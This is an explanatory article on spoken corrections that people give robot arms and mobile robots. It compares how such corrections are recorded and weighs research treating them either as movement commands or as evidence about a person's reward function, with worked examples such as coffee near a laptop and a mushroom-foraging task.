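# Spoken corrections people give robots during manipulation and navigation

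## What a spoken correction is and how researchers record one

In robotics, a spoken correction is a remark a person makes to try to change what a robot is doing wrong. People correct robot arms that pick up and carry objects (manipulation) and robots that drive or walk from place to place (navigation). Roboticists and linguists record these corrections, partly to build robots that can respond to them and partly because they are an unusual kind of talk that depends from moment to moment on the robot's movements.

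Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and its path will take the cup over an open laptop. A person watching might say "stop!", or "left", or, once the arm has begun to swing aside, "a bit more". They might instead say "not over the laptop", or "keep drinks away from electronics". All five could come from the same worry about a spill, but they ask for different things, and some apply for much longer than others.

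### Corrections, first instructions and repair

The same words can be an instruction or a correction, depending on what the robot has just done. *The Dynamics of Action Corrections in Situated Interaction*, by Raux and Nakano, gives the example of "turn left", which is an instruction before the robot has moved but a correction just after it has turned right. In their recordings of people guiding a simulated robot by voice, about 65% of the remarks that contained "left" were not corrections. Context helps identify corrections, but it doesn't remove all disagreement. Raux labelled the whole collection and Nakano labelled part of it again, both using the audio, the transcript and a timeline of the robot's movements. Their agreement on whether a remark was a correction was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.67 when they also had to say whether the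 robot had failed to act, acted wrongly or done the right thing but not enough of it.

The other remarks depend on the situation to different degrees. "A bit more" makes sense only after a movement has begun. "Keep drinks away from electronics" could also be said before the arm touches the cup, so only its timing makes it a correction. An action correction is therefore an utterance, whatever its wording, meant to change something the robot is physically doing, has done or has failed to do.

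The word "physically" distinguishes this kind of correction from a correction of something the robot said. If the robot says it will take the coffee to the kitchen and the listener replies "no, the study", the listener is correcting the robot's statement before the robot has moved. Raux and Nakano observe that most earlier research on corrections dealt with this second kind.

Conversation analysts, who study the detailed structure of ordinary talk, use the wider term "repair". Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks chose it in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* because people often fix things when nobody has made an audible mistake, such as when a speaker searches for a name. Correction, the replacement of something wrong with something right, is one type of repair. The researchers also found that in conversation people correct themselves far more often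 than they correct each other. An action correction always targets what another person or a machine does, so findings about everyday talk may not fully apply to it.

Conversations with robots include many repairs in which no action has gone wrong. *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of dialogues with a remote robot, includes an exchange in which a person tells the robot to go through "the doorway". The person then receives a text message saying that there is more than one doorway and asking if they mean the one on the left. The person repairs the instruction before the robot has moved, answering "the doorway to your left".

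### Movements and features

"Stop!", "left" and "a bit more" are motion-level corrections: each names a direction, an amount, a stop or a continuation. "Not over the laptop" and "keep drinks away from electronics" are feature-level corrections, which name a property of the situation that the speaker cares about. Roboticists have a compact way of writing down the difference, called a reward function, a formula that scores robot behaviour by how well it matches what a person wants. The commonest version is linear:

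R(trajectory) = θ · Φ(trajectory)

The trajectory is the path from start to finish. Φ (phi) is a list of measurements of that path, called features. θ (theta) is a list of weights, one for each feature, which set how much the feature counts and whether it counts for or against. The robot scores each path by multiplying each measurement by its weight and adding up the results, then takes the path with the highest total. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) uses this formula for robots that people push into place by hand, and *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it for pushes and speech together. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a robot carrying a cup had only three features: the length of the path, the distance from the table and the angle of the cup.

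Two features are enough for the coffee example: the length of the path and the cup's smallest distance from the laptop, both in centimetres. The robot starts with a weight of −1 on length and 0 on distance, so it prefers short paths and ignores the laptop. The numbers below are invented.

| Path | Length | Closest distance to laptop | Score with weights −1 and 0 | Score with weights −1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
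| Straight across | 80 | 5 | −80 | −70 |
| Bend to the left | 100 | 30 | −100 | −40 |
| Wide arc | 150 | 50 | −150 | −50 |

With the first pair of weights, the straight path scores best. If the person says "left" and the robot treats the word purely as an order, the cup moves to the second path for this trip only. The weights don't change, so the robot takes the straight path again on the next trip. "Not over the laptop" changes the weights. When the weight on distance from the laptop rises from 0 to 2, every path gets a new score, including the wide arc, which the person didn't mention. The bend to the left now scores best. The arc keeps the coffee further from the laptop, but it scores worse because it is longer.

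The difference matters most when objects move. If the laptop is further to the left tomorrow, the straight path might clear it by 30 centimetres and the left-hand bend by only 5. Under the new weights the straight path scores −20 and the bend −90, so the robot goes straight. A robot that had only stored "left" would take the bend and carry the coffee 5 centimetres from the laptop. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a nearly identical scene and relies on the same fact, that the person's concern about distance to the laptop holds wherever the laptop is.

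"Keep drinks away from electronics" goes further and changes the feature itself. Distance to the laptop becomes distance to the nearest electronic device, and it matters only when the robot is carrying a drink. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that generalizes in this way without being told to. Given "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop as something to avoid, then widens the feature to electronics in general. The model is guessing what the speaker would have said next. The guess is probably safe for coffee and phones, but according to the paper, the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

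Some remarks don't fit neatly into either level. "Stay even further away from the laptop" names both a feature and an amount, so it bears on both Φ and θ (FLEX uses only the feature). "Move to the right lane", which untrained people said to a simulated car in the study by Abi Nader and colleagues, names a place and matches none of the features in that car's formula. Even a bare "left" carries some information about what a person wants. Abi Nader and colleagues point out that one nudge of a steering wheel could mean "avoid the roadworks", "change lanes" or "stay near the puddles", and the spoken word is just as ambiguous. The distinction between motion level and feature level concerns what the words name, and what a good listener could infer from them is a separate, disputed question.

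### Four ways to collect corrections

To record spoken corrections, researchers need robots that make mistakes in front of people who will comment on them. A correction is live if the person gives it while the robot is still acting, and retrospective if they give it after an attempt has finished or after watching a recording of one. Each of the four usual ways of collecting corrections has a drawback.

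The oldest method is to have a person play the robot. Raux and Nakano paired 18 colleagues at Honda's American research institute to run a virtual convenience store. The "manager" saw the whole shop, including customers who blinked when they wanted something. The "operator" steered the robot clerk and had only a narrow, foggy view through its eyes. The two sat in separate rooms and could communicate only by speech. The computer logged every step and turn alongside the audio, so the researchers could measure, to a fraction of a second, the time between a movement and the remark that followed it. Eighteen ten-minute sessions produced 6,170 dialogue acts (roughly, stretches of speech with a single purpose), of which 826, or about 13%, were action corrections. The share ranged from 7% to 31% across speakers.

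This set-up preserves timing and tone. It also preserves spontaneity, since the managers were trying to score points in a game and nobody had asked them to correct anything. It even records sentences that speakers change partway through. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, videotaped people directing a partner who was building Lego models, and argue that speakers watch the listener and alter what they are saying while they say it. However, the speaker knows they are talking to a person, in Honda's case a colleague. Lukin and colleagues note that people instruct robots differently from how they instruct one another, and a person acting as the robot also makes human mistakes.

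In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person, the wizard, operates the robot while participants treat it as autonomous. This restores their belief that they are talking to a machine. SCOUT is the large example, with 93 speakers and 278 dialogues. Most of its experiments used two wizards, one to handle the conversation and one to drive. Speakers could phrase things however they liked, but the setup delayed their reactions. They pressed a button to talk, read replies as text, and followed the robot on a map and in still photographs that they had to request. In the exchange about the doorway, a minute passed between the spoken instruction and the message "moving". Speakers are unlikely to blurt out "no, the other way!" when they see a wrong turn only as a change on a map.

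Sanoubari, Iscen and colleagues (2024) used a faster version of this method in *Prosody for Intuitive Robotic Interface Design*. They put a four-legged robot in the same room as the speaker, and an operator turned whatever the speaker said or did into one of seven keyboard commands. Ten people who regularly worked with such robots produced 194 spoken commands in an hour and a half of video. When the researchers read the transcripts, most of the commands were ambiguous. The operator had been responding to prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness, rhythm and speed of the speech, which the transcripts left out.

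Wizards also make mistakes. Riek reviewed 54 Wizard-of-Oz experiments published from 2001 to 2011 and found that two (3.7%) reported measuring wizard error. This omission matters more for studying corrections than for most other purposes, because a wizard's mistake can prompt a person to correct the robot.

A third option is to let an autonomous robot run and have people correct it live. Abi Nader and colleagues had 12 expert users speak corrections to a robot arm through a microphone while pushing the arm with a hand controller, and 15 non-experts correct a car in a driving simulator. In this setup, both the errors and the delays come from the machine itself. Recording the audio took about a second, turning it into text took another one or two, and two calls to a language model took up to a second and a half each. In total, the robot processed a remark roughly three to six seconds after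 the person began speaking. This kind of data also includes people's real slips. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and another said "coin" for "cone".

Corrections recorded this way lose much of their spontaneity, though, because the participants had first watched the behaviour they were supposed to teach, and those in the study with the arm were told to speak and push at the same time. Tone tends to be lost too. Marge, Espy-Wilson and Ward (2020) point out in *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots*, a report from a workshop of speech and robotics researchers, that speech recognisers process the words and discard the prosody. A spoken correction therefore becomes text unless someone keeps and studies the audio.

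The easiest method is to have people type their corrections. In the user study of FLEX, 12 people watched a simulated arm follow its current path beside a goal path and typed a correction, five rounds for each of three tasks. The researchers had fixed the preference in advance (avoid electronics when carrying coffee, for example) so that they could score the result. They used a simulation for safety, because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. Typing removes tone, and Fox Tree and Clark (2013) note that a spoken channel can carry information beyond the words. Watching a replay also removes the timing of a correction. Once the arm has finished, people have no reason to say "stop!", and "a bit more" no longer refers to a movement in progress. The setup therefore favours corrections at the feature level, because people can mostly comment only on the whole path.

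Few recordings exist of people speaking naturally to robots. Marge and colleagues observed that most tests of how well robots understand language used clean, often well-formed written sentences, and they suggested collecting about a thousand hours of speech to robots. SCOUT's dialogues last about 20 minutes each and total about 93 hours, including silences.

The choice of recording method matters because researchers disagree about what a correction conveys. Some treat it as a command about the next movement. Others think it tells the robot what the person cares about, and that the movement only prompts the remark. A third view is that much of the message lies in when and how the person speaks, which the words alone leave out. The first two views can each be right in different situations. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and Ho (2022) find that instructions work better when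 an artificial agent has little autonomy, and that descriptions of what is good or bad work better when it will have to act independently. Recordings can at least partly settle the disagreements among the three views. Researchers need to know whether typed, staged and after-the-fact corrections resemble live speech, and whether the wording depends on the kind of failure. They also need to know how a fast robot, or one slow to respond, affects the timing and length of remarks, whether people's remarks change with experience, and how often people mention an object such as a laptop when they could just say "left".

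## The view that a correction is a command about the next movement

When a person watching a robot arm says "no, to the right", the plainest reading is that the arm should now go right. On this view, the robot has to work out a direction, and sometimes an amount, but it doesn't need to know why the speaker wants the change.

There are good reasons to read a correction such as "no, to the right" as a command about the next movement. The phrase is short, which matters when a cup is already close to a laptop. It also depends on what the robot is doing at that moment, since "no" rejects the current movement and "to the right" supplies another, without mentioning the task, which the robot already has. And the robot can obey at once. Even if its software doesn't represent laptops or spills, it can still move its arm right and avoid spilling on the keyboard.

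Because the robot obeys immediately, the speaker can see whether it understood, and can say "back a bit" if the arm swings too far. A misread command causes one bad movement, whereas a robot that treats a passing remark as a lasting preference may repeat the error in every later job. Simple commands are also useful in many tasks. In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) argue that a phrase like "to the left" is general and often doesn't depend on the robot's state, while other kinds of correction can depend more on context.

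The drawback, as in the coffee example, is that a robot that only obeys "left" will carry the cup over the laptop again on the next trip. Several research groups have still built robots that treat corrections as commands, and some have found ways to make a command's effect last.

### Phrases that move the arm directly

*Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators* (Broad, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that used a fixed set of possible meanings for corrections. A parser, which is software that turns a sentence into a structured meaning, matched the user's words to one of these meanings. A motion planner then looked for movements that would satisfy it, and the arm made them while the task was still under way. Cui and colleagues call the set brittle and hand-designed, and add that the planner needed a complete model of the robot's surroundings.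 A fixed set also limits what a correction can convey, since a remark that matches nothing in it has no effect.

In LILAC, the system that Cui and colleagues built, the arm moves only when the person steers it with a joystick, and the person's words determine what the joystick does. The arm's movements have six dimensions (three of position and three of rotation), but the joystick has only two axes. After the instruction "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick down brings the gripper to the book, and pushing it up or left carries the book towards the shelf. If the book arrives at a slant, neither axis will straighten it. The person says "tilt down a little bit", and pushing the stick left now tilts the gripper. Once the book is level, the person presses a button to cancel the correction.

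The software takes each new phrase through these steps:

1. It compares the phrase with those in its training data and substitutes the closest match.
2. GPT-3, a language model, judges whether the phrase depends on the scene. "Towards the blue marker" does. "Tilt down a little bit" doesn't, and in that case the system ignores where the arm and the objects are.
3. A small neural network produces a matrix B, which assigns each joystick axis a direction in the six-dimensional space of movements.
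4. The arm's movement is B · z, where z is the pair of numbers coming from the joystick.

Step 2 contains the command view in its purest form, because it defines "left" without reference to anything around the robot. The researchers chose this definition because they had so little training data, and it let them record "to the left" only once instead of in many different situations.

Twelve university students, aged 20 to 30, tried LILAC on a real robot arm at a desk. Four of them had operated a robot remotely before. The five tasks were throwing away crumpled paper, moving a marker pen into a tin, opening a drawer by a small knob, putting a book on a shelf with a few millimetres to spare, and "watering" a plant with marbles. Each student did three of the tasks, twice with each of three systems: LILAC, the same kind of joystick control without corrections, and a robot that attempted the task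 alone after hearing the instruction. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage. Its lead was statistically significant for grasping, carrying and finishing the task, but not for reaching the object. The students also rated it significantly higher on six of seven survey questions.

The study is much weaker evidence of what such people would say if left to themselves. The researchers recorded the training corrections themselves, in under two hours. They replayed successful demonstrations, stopped at random points, though nothing had gone wrong, and demonstrated a correction from there, with phrases such as "to the right", "rotate counterclockwise" and "no, move down towards the knob on the drawer". The software also replaces each new phrase with its nearest neighbour in the training data, so a student's own wording only selected one of the researchers' phrases.

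Some students soon gave up the joystick controls that came with the task instruction and did most of the work in correction mode, moving the arm along one axis at a time. This is weak evidence that people prefer to correct robots with movement commands. The system handled only directions and places to go, so the students had little reason to try anything else.

One misunderstanding arose because some people meant "rotate" and "tilt" from their own point of view and others from the robot's, so even a bare command can need interpreting. The system also couldn't handle "no, the other way" or "undo that", because it considers only the latest phrase and has nothing to reverse. This is a slight problem for the command view, since "the other way" is almost purely a command about the present movement, yet to obey it a robot must at least remember what it was just doing.

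LILAC also fits the finding by Sumers, Hawkins and Ho that instructions work best when an artificial agent has little autonomy. The arm in the LILAC study had almost none, since it stopped whenever the person let go of the joystick.

### Phrases that become training data

A robot can treat a correction as a command and still learn from it. OLAF, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, does this by rewriting the record of what the robot did.

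In one example, the robot has to put a can of tomato sauce in a basket, but it heads off to the right. The person presses a stop button and enters "Stop. To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left." The language model GPT-4 receives this sentence, the positions of the arm and the objects, and a list of simple movements, each a shift or a turn in a single dimension, and picks the movement that best fits the sentence. OLAF adds that movement to the arm's recorded movements from the last 15 time steps before the stop, or about two seconds. The researchers chose that window because people usually take a second or two to notice a mistake and react. In the altered recording, the arm moves left instead of right. The robot's control network then trains on the altered recordings and the original demonstrations.

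Liu and colleagues point out that "move to the left" would be bad advice when the target is on the right. They therefore train the network to connect the better movement with what the cameras showed at the time, rather than storing the sentence, so that the robot will go left in similar scenes. This partly answers the complaint that commands don't last. But the robot still has no access to the speaker's reason, and whether it does the right thing in a new scene depends on which scenes the network treats as similar.

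OLAF also directly compares feedback that names a movement with feedback that names only a goal. In four simulated tasks, "long" feedback gave a direction and an object ("Move toward to the left to grasp the cup"), while "short" feedback gave only the object ("Move closer to the cup"). Without any relabelling, the robots succeeded in 46.0% of trials on average. When GPT-4 chose better movements without human feedback, the average was 55.4%. Short feedback raised this by 2 percentage points to 57.4%, and adding a direction raised it by another 6.4 points to 63.8%.

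This is fairly good evidence for the command view, since the direction was what GPT-4 most needed from the person. In one printed example, GPT-4 got the arm's position relative to a handle wrong but still chose the right movement because the person had written "move backwards". A listener with better spatial reasoning than a 2023 language model would presumably gain less from directions. The comparison also doesn't show which style people prefer, since the researchers set the two styles as experimental conditions.

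The paper describes OLAF as a system for ordinary users, but a single final-year computer science undergraduate with no robotics experience typed all the corrections. In the tests on a real arm, a doctoral student with robotics experience also took over the controls to rescue failing attempts. Relabelling raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% on one two-object task and from 52.9% to 70.6% on another, over 34 trials each. The comparison robots had learned from the same rescues, so the difference comes from the relabelled movements.

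In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), Shi, Hu and colleagues had people speak into a microphone while a two-armed robot worked. The robot runs two trained networks. Every four seconds, the upper one outputs a short sentence based on the scene, such as "pick up the sponge", and the lower one turns the sentence into movements. When something goes wrong, the person says "stop" or "pardon" and then gives a correction, such as "move a bit to the left". The correction temporarily replaces the upper network's sentence, and the lower network carries it out. The system also saves the correction with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption. Later training teaches the upper network to output the same sentence in similar scenes.

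The three tasks were packing a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag, scooping ingredients for trail mix, and wiping sticky sweets off a plate. Over 20 trials per condition, live corrections raised success by 25 to 50 percentage points across the stages of bag packing, by 30 to 45 for the trail mix and by 15 to 25 for the plate. After further training on the corrections, the robot did almost as well with nobody speaking, improving on its original success rate by 20 to 45 points for the bag, 15 to 20 for the trail mix and 15 to 25 for the plate. The upper network rarely issued corrections before this training, but afterwards it would send the lower network the instruction "open the gripper wider" before another attempt at grasping.

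The operators who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, but they were familiar with the robot because they also collected the demonstrations, including 1,170 for the bag alone. While recording, they said what they were about to do and then did it by remote control. When they made a mistake, they pressed a separate foot pedal, said how they would recover, and then did it. Many of the correction phrases in the training data therefore describe how operators were about to fix their own mistakes, and each is followed immediately by the movement it describes. This kind of speech fits the view that a correction is a command, but it is unlike that of a bystander who has to react to a machine.

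Another part of the vocabulary came from watching the robot fail. If an operator wanted to tell the robot to adjust its gripper, the team added that correction to the next round of data collection. For bag packing, the corrections from the microphone fill 2,028 segments but contain only 120 different commands, perhaps because a few kinds of slip kept recurring or because the operators knew which phrases worked.

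Some of the phrases are only loosely movement commands. "Use the sponge to open the bag wider" describes a way to use a tool, and "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag" describes a result. The system treats both like "move a bit to the left" and passes the sentence to the lower network as the next thing to do. How well this works depends on that network. Shi and colleagues note that even with a person correcting it live, the robot was far from perfect, because it couldn't reliably carry out what the person asked.

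### One sentence as a short push

CorrectVLA takes this view further than any of these systems. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vision-language-action (VLA) policies, trained models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The policies receive no further training. A person watches a failed attempt and writes one sentence, which CorrectVLA turns into a brief push on the arm.

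The language model GPT-5 mini reduces each clause of the sentence to four items. For "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" they are:

- the dimension: z, the vertical axis
- the direction: −1, meaning down
- the size: "more"
- the time window: from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds into the attempt

The size has to be one of three words, each with its own range. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8 and "much" means 0.8 to 1.0. GPT-5 mini picks a number within the range. The push then grows from zero at the start of the window to its full size and shrinks back to zero at the end:

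corrected action = policy's action + w · φ(t)

Here w is the signed size and φ(t) is the rise and fall. In the table below, w is −0.6, the peak comes halfway through the window, and the policy alone would lower the arm at a steady 0.2 of the maximum. The policy's numbers are invented, and a real policy would adjust its movements as the arm descended.

| Time (seconds) | Policy's own vertical action | Push | Total |
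|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1.25 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 1.50 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 1.75 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 2.50 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

After two seconds, the policy controls the arm without correction again. The push only has to bring the arm to a position from which the policy can finish the task, as when someone jogs a stuck drawer and it then slides open.

Kwon and colleagues expected this to help with only some failures, and they sorted the failures to find out which. They ran two VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated household tasks whose instructions were new to both. One annotator then labelled every instruction that led to at least one failure, 73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5.

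| Failure mode | What happens | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Misreads a phrase like "the middle bowl" and goes to another bowl | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Picks the wrong object, such as a can when the instruction says milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right target but moves too far, not far enough, or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes one step and abandons the next | 5% | 7% |

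Kwon and colleagues wrote corrections only for tasks that failed through execution misalignment, because only in those failures does the robot have the right target and the right plan. On familiar simulated tasks, reruns with the push recovered 65 of 139 failures, which would lift overall success from 93.1% to 96.3%. On unfamiliar tasks, reruns recovered 33 of 328 failures, a rise from 27.1% to 34.4%. The 328 include every failure mode, and 33 is about half the number due to execution misalignment alone, which was 64. The method did best where the robot failed the same way each time. It recovered nine of ten failed attempts to put a black bowl in a drawer, but did worst on closing the drawer, where the failures varied.

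These simulated figures can only go up, because the push was used only after a failure. Replaying it on every attempt can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded:

gain = p · ρ − (1 − p) · β

In this formula, p is the usual failure rate, ρ is the share of failures that the push rescues, and β is the share of successes that it ruins. On a task of putting a mug in a microwave, the robot failed in 9 of 50 attempts. The push rescued 5 of those failures and ruined 8 of the 41 successes, so p · ρ is 0.10, (1 − p) · β is 0.16, and the gain is −0.06, a net loss of three successes. A person correcting the robot live would have less of this problem, since people can keep quiet when things are going well.

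On a real arm, Kwon and colleagues replayed the push on every trial, and luck is unlikely to explain the results. After they moved the robot's base, a policy that had picked and placed objects with 95% success began missing its grasps. With familiar objects, one sentence of correction per failing run of ten trials raised success from 10 of 30 to 30 of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes, which fail because the robot lacks a plan, stayed at 0 of 30 with or without a correction.

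So a push of this kind can help with fewer than a quarter of the failing instructions. A short command might still help with the rest. A person who sees the robot go for the wrong bowl will probably say "no, the other bowl", which is brief, concerns what the robot is doing now and calls for immediate action. But it names a target, which a shift along an axis can't express. The command view can accommodate such remarks if a command may concern the next action in general, not only the next movement.

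CorrectVLA is weak evidence about how people talk. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, taking 40 to 80 seconds per sentence on the real robot, and ran no user study. The corrections also name a time window in seconds, which few people would do. Someone who says "down a bit more" while the arm is moving conveys the time by speaking at that moment. The window for the black bowl ran from 0.0 to 0.5 seconds, too early for an onlooker to see the mistake coming and speak in time, so that correction could only be given afterward, as advice for the next attempt.

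When Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the video of a failure and asked it for the same kind of correction, its corrections fixed none of the simulated failures in up to ten tries each. They infer that people contribute a calibrated sense of how large the error was and when it happened. That may be right, but they compared one small model, given a simple prompt, with researchers who knew how their own system worked and could revise a correction that failed. Some of the calibration also comes from the system's settings, since the person says only "slightly", "more" or "much", and the researchers had tuned the ranges for those words in simulation beforehand.

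### When the robot doesn't take the command

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* that adding a sentence like "lower the gripper further" to a VLA policy's instruction usually makes the policy perform worse. They call such sentences How-level instructions because they specify how to do a task rather than which task to do.

Researchers ran five publicly available VLA policies on simulated pick-and-place tasks and collected the failures. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a video of each failure and a timeline of the robot's movements, and it wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers checked 50 of these corrections by hand and judged that 44 had identified the real cause. Then they reran each failed episode from the same starting position. A plain retry changed only the random seed, which determines the chance variation in the policy's movements.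 Other reruns kept the original seed and added the correction, a reversed version of it ("left" for "right", say) or a neutral sentence asking the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. If the policies were using the corrections, the corrected reruns should have done best and the reversed ones worst.

The table gives the share of failed episodes that succeeded on the rerun. Its first row covers the public policies, and the other two cover versions that the researchers trained later.

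| Policies | Failed episodes | Plain retry | Neutral sentence | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public versions | 684 | 20.9% | 19.7% | 10.2% | 8.2% |
| Retrained on task instructions only | 1,046 | 13.1% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Retrained with movement descriptions | 963 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

With the public policies, a plain retry rescued about twice as many episodes as a correction did. The retry did better with all five policies, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. Changing the seed doesn't explain the gap, because corrections combined with the new seed rescued just 10.8%. Extra words don't explain it either, because the neutral sentence did nearly as well as the retry. The policies evidently reacted to the corrections, but not to their meaning.

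Advice during the task didn't help either. When a second model monitored the robot and added a correction each time it detected a failure, the success rate stayed roughly the same. When it added a new instruction at every check, the success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for the three general policies and 17 for the two designed to follow instructions better.

Park and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. In most robot datasets, a single sentence such as "put the carrot on the plate" describes a whole episode, in which the arm reaches, grasps, lifts and lowers. A policy can learn from this which task to do, but the data has few examples that connect words with particular movements. To test this, the researchers retrained the same five kinds of policy with 272,662 sentences describing what the arm does in each segment of an episode. They compared the arm's path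 after a correction with its path after the reversed correction. In the public policies, the paths differed in the stated direction 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After retraining, they did so 84% of the time.

That result agrees with *Yell At Your Robot*, in which spoken commands did change what the robot did, after its lower network had learned from operators who narrated each skill as they performed it. It also agrees with CorrectVLA, which adds the push directly to the policy's movements, so the policy doesn't need to understand the correction. Treating a correction as a command assumes that the robot can obey at once, which depends on its training as much as on the phrase.

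Obeying didn't guarantee success, however. The retrained policies still recovered slightly fewer episodes with a correction than with a plain retry (last row of the table). One possible reason is that the obedience test measured only direction. An arm that moves down as instructed but stops a centimetre short passes the test and still misses the carrot. The policies also failed with instructions unlike those in their new training data. When an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot and the instruction specified which side was open, every successful attempt by every policy went over the barrier.

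Kwon and colleagues didn't include plain retries in their CorrectVLA simulations, so some of the 65 and 33 recoveries may have been luck. We can't simply subtract Park's retry rate from Kwon's figures, because the two studies used different policies and tasks. GPT-5 mini rescued nothing in repeated tries, which suggests that luck played a small part, though badly aimed pushes could also have ruined attempts that would otherwise have worked.

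None of this is evidence against the command view as an account of what people mean. A model wrote the corrections in Park's study, and in the main experiment the robot received them as advice before it started to move. About 90% specified when to act, as in "Lower the gripper further down before closing it", which a person watching the arm descend might shorten to "lower". The policies' failure to use such sentences does not show whether people would have said them, or would have mentioned the carrot, the barrier or the reason instead.

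## The view that a correction says what the person cares about

Some researchers treat remarks such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" as evidence about the reward function. The robot infers what the speaker wants in general, then chooses its own movements. This remark gives the robot more information than "left" would, because it names the object that matters and the harm the speaker fears. But it contains no direction or distance, so an arm that could only follow movement commands couldn't use it.

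The best argument for reading a correction as a statement of what the person cares about is that it then applies to movements the arm hasn't made yet, on other days and from other starting points. The speaker also doesn't need to understand the arm. Steering a gripper around a laptop by voice takes some spatial skill, but anyone can say they don't want the laptop to get wet. Words can also refer to absent things. Sumers and colleagues give the example of an expert who warns a forager about poisonous mushrooms before the forager comes across any. Someone could similarly tell a robot about a phone that is still in their pocket.

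A movement alone doesn't show why the person made it. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) point out that a person who guides a robot arm along a curve past a laptop may want it to avoid the laptop or to stay near the human. Saying "Stay away from my laptop" removes most of the doubt about which they meant.

### When a description beats an instruction

A helpful speaker won't always give the reason, though. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues argue that the best choice depends on how long the listener will have to act on the advice. In their mushroom hunt, a guide knows what every mushroom is worth and a tourist doesn't. Each mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and texture. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. This is the linear reward formula again, with colours and textures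 as the features. Each patch holds three of the nine kinds, and the tourist takes one mushroom. The guide sees only the first patch and makes one remark, which can take two forms.

- **An instruction** names an action, such as "take the spotted green one". The tourist takes that kind if the patch has it and otherwise picks at random. Formally, it is a partial policy: it fixes what to do in some situations and leaves the rest open.
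- **A description** gives the value of one feature, such as "green is worth +2". The tourist discards every set of weights θ that disagrees with it, treats the other features as equally likely to be good or bad, and favours the mushroom with the highest expected value.

The number of patches the tourist will visit is the horizon, H. The guide scores each possible remark u like this:

U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u)

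U_present is the reward the tourist can expect in the patch the guide can see. U_future is the average reward over all 84 patches the tourist might come to later.

Suppose the first patch holds a spotted green mushroom (+3), a striped green one (+1) and a spotted blue one (−1). A tourist told "Take the spotted green one" earns 3 in that patch. Only a third of later patches have a spotted green mushroom. In the rest, the tourist picks at random among the other kinds, which are worth −0.375 on average. The tourist therefore earns an average of ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × (−0.375) = 0.75 per later patch.

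A tourist who hears "Green is worth +2" earns only 2 in the first patch, because the tourist can't tell which of the two green mushrooms is better. But 64 of the 84 possible patches contain a green mushroom, worth 2 on average, and the other 20 yield an average of −1, so the tourist averages 1.29 per later patch. The table gives the totals for a tourist who always takes the mushroom that looks best (the published model adds a little randomness).

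| Patches visited (H) | "Take the spotted green one" | "Green is worth +2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.29 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 4.57 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 5.86 |

From this patch, the description overtakes the instruction at H = 3. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated speakers starting from all 84 patches and found the same threshold. Speakers who could use either form used only descriptions when H was greater than 2.

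The threshold depends on the number of mushrooms in the patch. With three, one feature is often enough to single out the best, so a description works nearly as well as an instruction. With five, instructions became more useful. A robot arm has far more than five possible paths, so the threshold is probably higher than 2 for someone correcting an arm as it carries a coffee cup.

People behaved roughly as the model predicts. In an online experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists who were about to visit one, two or four patches. Of their 2,772 remarks, 1,203 were instructions and 1,569 descriptions. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others. They were more honest than the guides in the model, who may say that "spotted" is worth +2 to make sure that the tourist picks it. Most people gave the true value of +1, which makes a description safer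 to treat as evidence.

However, the participants chose between buttons labelled "Instruct Them" and "Teach Them", then built each remark from drop-down menus rather than speaking. They had learned in training that an instruction would fail wherever the named mushroom was missing. The experiment shows that people understand the trade-off when someone explains it to them, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would say aloud to a moving robot.

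The same work describes how a listener can learn about rewards from plain commands. The listener considers which values would have led a helpful speaker to choose the remark, and updates its beliefs to match. On the remarks from the experiment, this raised the average reward in future patches from 0.79 to 0.94, out of a possible 1.75. The whole gain came from instructions, while descriptions did slightly worse than when the listener took them literally. A robot could therefore obey "left" and also use it to infer what the person cares about.

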